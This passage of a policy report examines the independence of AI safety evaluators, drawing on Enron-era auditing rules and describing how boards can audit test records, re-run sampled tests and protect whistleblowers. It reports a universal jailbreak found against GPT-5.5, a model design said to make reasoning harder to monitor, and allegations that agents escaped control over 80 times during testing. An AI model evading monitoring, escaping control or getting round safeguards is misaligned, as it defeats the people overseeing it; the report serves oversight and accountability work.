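| California SB 813 | Nobody | Broad principles; detailed criteria to follow | 2027; criteria due by 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | None | 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest developers | Verifiers would need a licence | Not enacted |
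| White House accord | Six signatories, by promise | None that anyone can enforce | 29 September 2026 |

Illinois could solve much of its problem by adopting California's definition. This would also spare auditors from working under two sets of rules. More such laws are likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

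### Enron and Arthur Andersen

American rules for financial auditors are much more detailed than any of these, largely because of the collapse of Enron, an energy company. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, and several of Enron's financial executives had come from Andersen.

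Enron used a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen, Enron's auditor, advised on some of them and then approved the accounts that depended on that advice. The Powers report, a 2002 investigation by Enron's board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of deals with the partnerships. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods. In March 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

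In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and the next month it filed for bankruptcy. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then the firm had closed.

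Consulting may not have corrupted Andersen's audit of Enron, since Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose even if it had sold Enron nothing else. But the extra work doubled the fees Andersen risked losing by being strict, and it left Andersen judging transactions it had helped to design. Andersen had already separated from one consulting business, which became Accenture, and had built another. A firm that gives up consulting voluntarily can return to it when it is lucrative.

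### What financial auditors can't do

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The SEC enforces the act's auditor independence provisions along with its own Rule 2-01, and a separate board inspects the audit firms. These rules cover auditors of companies that sell shares to the American public, so they will apply to whoever audits Anthropic's accounts after its planned listing, but not to anyone who tests its models.

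Under the SEC's Rule 2-01, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. The SEC considers whether a relationship gives the auditor a shared or conflicting interest with the client, makes it audit its own work, or puts it in the role of the client's manager or advocate. The rule also bars auditors from investing directly in a client and from charging fees that depend on the result.

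The Act bans auditors from selling their audit clients most of the services that Andersen sold Enron. Auditors can't keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, carry out its internal audits, value its assets or act as its managers. They can provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them beforehand. That committee, made up of independent directors, also hires and pays the auditor.

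Under SEC rules, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years, and they may not return to that client's audit for another five. Five years would be far too long for AI evaluators, because a developer can replace its main model several times in one year.

Under the cooling-off rule, an entire audit firm loses its independence and can't audit a client if the client's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on the client's audit for the firm in the previous year. The firm has a strong reason to keep track of its auditors' plans, because it could lose a client if one of them takes such a job too soon. California's AI law instead restricts the individual, and only until the audit ends.

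The SEC has also acted against joint business between auditors and their clients. In 2004 it barred the accounting firm Ernst & Young for six months from taking on new audit clients listed in the United States, because the firm had audited the software company PeopleSoft while earning money from installing PeopleSoft's products for other businesses. This is close to Accenture's position at Anthropic. Under the financial rules, a firm with that much shared business could not have been the auditor.

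### Whether the rules improved audits

Researchers disagree about how much harm auditors' consulting work did. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors with high consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail.

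Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) tested the ban more directly in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* by comparing companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that didn't. Fees for financial system design and internal auditing, two services that Congress banned, were not significantly linked to later corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors got to know the business better.

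These studies compare companies that chose how much consulting to buy, so they can't show what a ban does. Badly run companies, for example, might both buy more advice and produce worse accounts. The averages could also hide a few disasters like Enron. Still, the studies suggest that banning consulting removes less bias than people expected after the scandal, probably because the client still hires the auditor and pays for the audit.

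The evidence for rotation is somewhat better. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied Chinese records of the corrections that auditors made before companies published their accounts. They found that auditors made more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner probably took more care because a colleague was about to see the work. An AI evaluation firm could get some of this benefit by telling a team in advance that another team will take over its files.

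Findings on cooling-off periods conflict. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found more signs of managed profits at companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their executives or directors. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such problem among executives hired from the company's auditor. A one-year gap is still a reasonable precaution because it imposes little burden, but its benefit is unproven.

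### One evaluator under three rules

Suppose Larkfield, an invented evaluation firm, earns $40 million a year, including $2 million from a developer that uses its software to monitor AI agents. Larkfield installed the software and adapted it to the developer's systems. The developer now offers Larkfield another $600,000 to check whether the developer's safeguards match its published framework and whether a new model can evade the monitoring.

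Rule 2-01 doesn't cover this work, but the table shows whether the work would pass the rule's tests if a legislature extended them to AI evaluators.

| Situation | EU Code of Practice | California AB 1405 | SEC Rule 2-01, by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield supplies the monitoring software | Probably allowed | Barred from judging the monitoring; doubtful for the rest | Barred |
| It supplies only software for staff expenses | Probably allowed | Doubtful | Probably barred |
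| It sold its monitoring software business three months ago | Allowed | Still barred from judging the monitoring | Barred if the audit covers the months before the sale |

Under the EU Code, the main question is whether Larkfield depends on the developer. The two contracts together make up 6.5 per cent of its income, which is below even the strictest of the usual caps on income from one client, and Larkfield could probably survive losing both. If it earned only $4 million a year, the same contracts would be 65 per cent of its income, and it would clearly depend on the developer.

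California's self-review rule applies to contracts of any size, so Larkfield couldn't judge the monitoring it set up for this developer even if the software had earned it only $1,000. The result might be different if the developer had bought a standard program and installed it without help, because Larkfield would have designed nothing "for the auditee". For the other safeguards, the agency would have to decide whether the software contract would reasonably be expected to impair Larkfield's independence. It probably would, because the contract is worth more than three times the audit fee every year.

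Rule 2-01 bars an auditor from any direct business relationship with an audit client, apart from providing professional services and making ordinary purchases. Larkfield is the seller, so even the expenses software would probably disqualify it. The rule covers both the period under audit and the time the auditor spends on the work, so Larkfield couldn't become independent by selling the business just before it signed the contract.

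If the Commission wanted to appoint Larkfield as its own expert, it would have to take the software contract into account even three months after the sale, because the Commission considers at least the previous year. But it could still appoint the firm.

The EU Code is too lenient in Larkfield's case. A firm shouldn't certify its own monitoring software, however rich it is, and a dependence test can't detect that problem. The SEC's approach is clear and hard to evade, but if applied to AI, it might exclude a competent evaluator over a minor sale. California's self-review ban deals with the worst part of the conflict and lets another firm test the monitoring while Larkfield's other ties are assessed separately.

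If no other firm can test the monitoring, the Code lets the developer go ahead without an outside evaluator once it has searched properly for one and allowed for the uncertainty. AB 1405 has no exception for a shortage of auditors, so Larkfield would have to refuse the work.

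## Checking that the separation holds

A company can adopt good rules on conflicts of interest and then ignore them in the week before a launch. A member of the board's safety committee, or an auditor the committee hires, usually has to find out whether this happens. She can't watch every test, so she has to check records, repeat some of the tests, and rely on what employees are willing to tell her. She should choose which releases to examine herself, because managers would probably pick ones that went well.

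### Six records to ask for

For each release she needs the original, dated records, since a summary written afterwards may leave out the awkward parts.

| Record | Pattern worth a question | What it could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict register, the list of declared interests | Very few entries | Staff hide their interests or don't know the rules | The company lists stock once for the whole team |
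| Recusal log | No senior person has ever stepped aside | The rules bind only junior staff | Managers reassign work before a conflict becomes actual |
| Changes to tests and pass marks after results | Nearly all of them help the model pass | Someone looked for errors only in bad results | The original test was faulty |
| Drafts before and after the company's comments | The findings become milder | The company negotiated the conclusions | The company corrected mistakes |
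| Overruled recommendations | None, or a cluster before big launches | Evaluators have given up objecting, or executives ignore them | The two sides agreed, or the evaluators were too cautious |
| Staff departures | Several testers leave after a disputed release | Managers pushed them out | A rival offered better pay |

No pattern in the table proves anything by itself, so she should compare these records with others that the evaluators don't keep. For example, she can pick ten people named in the test logs and look up their stock grants and internal job applications. If three of the ten had applied to the product team and only one declared it, the register is incomplete, though the other two may have forgotten to declare it. She can also compare the recusal log with records of who opened which files. A tester who stepped aside on 5 March but opened the test logs on 8 March may have broken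 the screen or may have been handing over to a colleague, as Ines did.

Changes made after the results came in deserve the most time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a page of safety results for a model released in April 2026, contains an ordinary example. In a footnote, OpenAI says it investigated one score and traced it to requests to translate disallowed content, which don't break its policies. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI published it for readers to judge. An auditor would still ask whether anyone investigated the good scores as thoroughly. Suppose a team investigates nine of its ten failed tests and only one of its 30 passes. If errors are equally common in both groups, the team will correct most of the errors that lowered the model's score and almost none of those that raised it.

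A reviewer checking the separation has to see unredacted drafts of an outside evaluator's report. A developer may have the right to remove a password or a training method, but that doesn't justify changing "the safeguard failed" to "the safeguard could be improved". If the evaluator softened the sentence after talking to the company, the reviewer should ask what new evidence the evaluator received.

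An empty list of overruled recommendations is harder to interpret than a long one, because people may have voiced doubts that nobody wrote down as a recommendation. This can easily happen with a vague unease, such as some testers had about GPT-4o. The reviewer should therefore also read the messages that evaluators and executives exchanged in the last few days before the decision.

Departures are easy to over-interpret. If 15 per cent of a company's staff leave each year, a testing team of 20 will lose three people a year on average, and five or more in about one year in six by chance alone. A director will learn more by asking former testers why they left, without management present. Some people give their reasons publicly. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned in late September and wrote in The Atlantic that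 the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. One critic's article isn't conclusive, but it gives a director good reason to ring him and ask for examples.

### Repeating a random sample of tests

An auditor can also have someone else repeat some of the tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Suppose a team submits 40 results and has shaded four of them, meaning that it made them look safer than the tests justified. The auditor picks eight of the 40 at random. The chance that her sample misses all four shaded results is

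32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 ≈ 0.39

so she has about a 61 per cent chance of re-running at least one. If she picks 16, the chance of missing all four falls to 24/40 × 23/39 × 22/38 × 21/37 ≈ 0.12, and her chance of re-running at least one rises to about 88 per cent.

A sample is much less likely to catch a single distortion. If the team distorted only one result, eight re-runs have a 20 per cent chance of including it and 16 have a 40 per cent chance. The auditor should therefore always repeat the few results that decided the release and choose the rest at random. She should make the selection herself, after the team has submitted everything, so that nobody knows beforehand which results will go unchecked.

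A second tester who re-runs a shaded result may not notice the shading. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the four shaded results falls to about 35 per cent with eight re-runs and 60 per cent with 16.

A mismatch between two testers' results doesn't prove bad faith, because AI models don't give the same answer every time. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of five, an honest tester who lets it try ten times has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing no success and reporting that the model can't do it. A team that ran 40 such tests would get about four wrong even if nobody distorted the results. The two testers may also have used different settings, or an engineer may have updated the model between their tests.

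The direction of the mismatches is more informative than their number. When two people run identical tests, chance should make the first result look too safe about as often as too dangerous. If six results don't match, chance alone would make all six originals favour release only about once in 64 times. Even then, the cause could be an unnoticed fault in the scoring program. The auditor should show the team the mismatches and ask for an explanation before accusing anyone, and she should keep the original logs where the team can't edit them.

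### GPT-5.5 and a check that nobody finished

Repeating a test requires a working copy of the right version of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute had trouble with this when it tested GPT-5.5. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI intended to offer the model to the general public, so it mattered a great deal whether its safeguards would block dangerous requests.

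The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration issue. The issue was in the deployed version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

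OpenAI's account is more reassuring. The company said it had dealt with the jailbreak, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as the company's strongest to date. The blocking result is real evidence, but it covers only jailbreaks that somebody had already found. The institute had found a new one in six hours, and it had no chance to try again on the launch version.

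Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the *Transformer* article, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might hold, and that OpenAI could also catch misuse by monitoring requests and banning accounts.

None of these accounts suggests that OpenAI caused the problem to avoid a test, and a wrong setting is an easy mistake to make just before a launch. An auditor would need to know when each side noticed the problem, how long a repair would have taken, and who decided to go ahead. If a repair would have taken two days, the company put its launch date ahead of the check. The decision is easier to defend if a repair would have taken a month and the people who decided knew the check was unfinished. In either case, the company should record that the evaluator did not verify the final safeguards, and give it a working copy by a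 fixed date after the launch.

### Reporting channels and the 2024 exit agreements

Records and repeated tests won't reveal that a product head pressured a tester over lunch. The committee will learn of this only if the tester tells someone, so she needs a way to reach the committee without going through her manager. An outside law firm can receive reports for the committee, as long as it doesn't also defend the company against its employees.

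Anonymity gives limited protection in a small team. If a team has three biologists, anyone who reads a complaint about a biology test can guess who wrote it. The company therefore also has to protect people whose names are known. It can require the committee's approval before anyone dismisses, demotes or transfers an employee who has reported a concern in the past year. The company could still dismiss her for stealing secrets, but the managers she complained about couldn't make that decision alone. An auditor can check whether the protection works by comparing the later pay and promotions of people who reported concerns with those of similar colleagues.

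California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives some of this protection to employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A developer can't retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The Act doesn't list outside evaluators among these recipients, so an employee who tells METR about a danger has to rely on other laws or her employer's policy.

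In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention the agreement, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

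OpenAI's assurance that it never used the provision may well be true, but an employee who had read the agreement still had a reason to keep quiet for as long as she owned the shares. The auditor should therefore read the company's standard exit agreements and any settlements with individual testers, and check that none of them stops a former employee from speaking to regulators, the board or the company's evaluators.

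### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The dismissals reportedly followed a September press article about the company's Astra model, whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 pm, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety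 researchers over Signal chats*.

OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. On 9 October the company added that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the decision was related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the statement in full. OpenAI has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but hasn't published the details.

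The researchers deny leaking anything to the press, and each reports a different explanation from the company. Korbak, OpenAI's main contact for METR over the summer, says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. It didn't tell him which statements it objected to or when he had made them, and it put nothing in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

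Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He was working with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning visible. According to the researchers' open letter, he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had support from directors and executives.

Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She says she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

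Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after investigating how they had handled information, and that contact with outsiders was part of the dispute. It isn't yet publicly known whether any of them leaked a secret, or whether their criticism influenced the decision. The Wall Street Journal's first report didn't connect the dismissals to Korbak's work with METR, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The three had criticised the company openly. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI's supporters can cite that post as evidence that the company tolerated dissent, though he lost his job three weeks later.

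OpenAI has a reasonable case for some secrecy. A company has to be able to fire someone who gives away a model's design, and it shouldn't publish former employees' private messages to win an argument. Disappearing messages can also hide a leak, although many people use them as a routine precaution. But OpenAI's silence leaves its remaining staff unable to tell which contacts with evaluators could get them fired.

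The company's Safety and Security Committee could settle much of this without publishing anything private. It could have an outside lawyer read the investigation file, interview both sides, and find out whether the rules the three allegedly broke existed in writing at the time. The lawyer should also compare their treatment with that of employees who mishandled similar information but hadn't criticised the company, and check whether anyone the three had criticised took part in the decision. The committee could then publish a short conclusion.

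### The effect on contact with evaluators

Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to outside groups, according to CNBC (2026). Wang feared that employees would not dare to tell auditors "what's really going on". These are second-hand reports from people with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Wang's fear is still plausible, because an engineer who isn't sure whether an answer counts as sensitive will probably give a shorter one, and the evaluator may never learn what she left out.

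Korbak had also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That didn't happen, though METR's pilot is narrower than it had proposed.

According to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI in a letter dated 8 October to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, so clear rules would be better evidence.

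Such rules should list the evaluators, the subjects employees may discuss with them and the messaging apps employees may use, and should name someone who answers questions about unclear cases within a day. An auditor can check how well the rules work by asking ten randomly chosen engineers whether they may tell METR about a failed monitor. If the engineers give four different answers, the company hasn't explained the rules well enough to dismiss anyone for a borderline breach.

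OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company had used this as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. These two disputed cases are a good reason for directors to review the next such dismissal before it takes effect, though they don't establish a habit of retaliation.

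### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and its business, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. It also claims that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by supplying little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

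IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on these allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is the company's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His answer is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but escapes at other companies can't show whether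 OpenAI followed its own policies.

The state wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count the violations differently, but the testing orders would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

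California's attorney general has also invited anyone with relevant information to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This gives employees who distrust internal channels a way to report concerns outside the company.

OpenAI's directors can find out whether managers broke the company's policies without waiting for a verdict. They can ask for the unredacted warnings from before July, the rules that applied at the time, and the names of those who decided to continue testing. But the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a defendant, so its members have an interest in finding no wrongdoing. They should give the inquiry to a lawyer who has no part in defending the suit.
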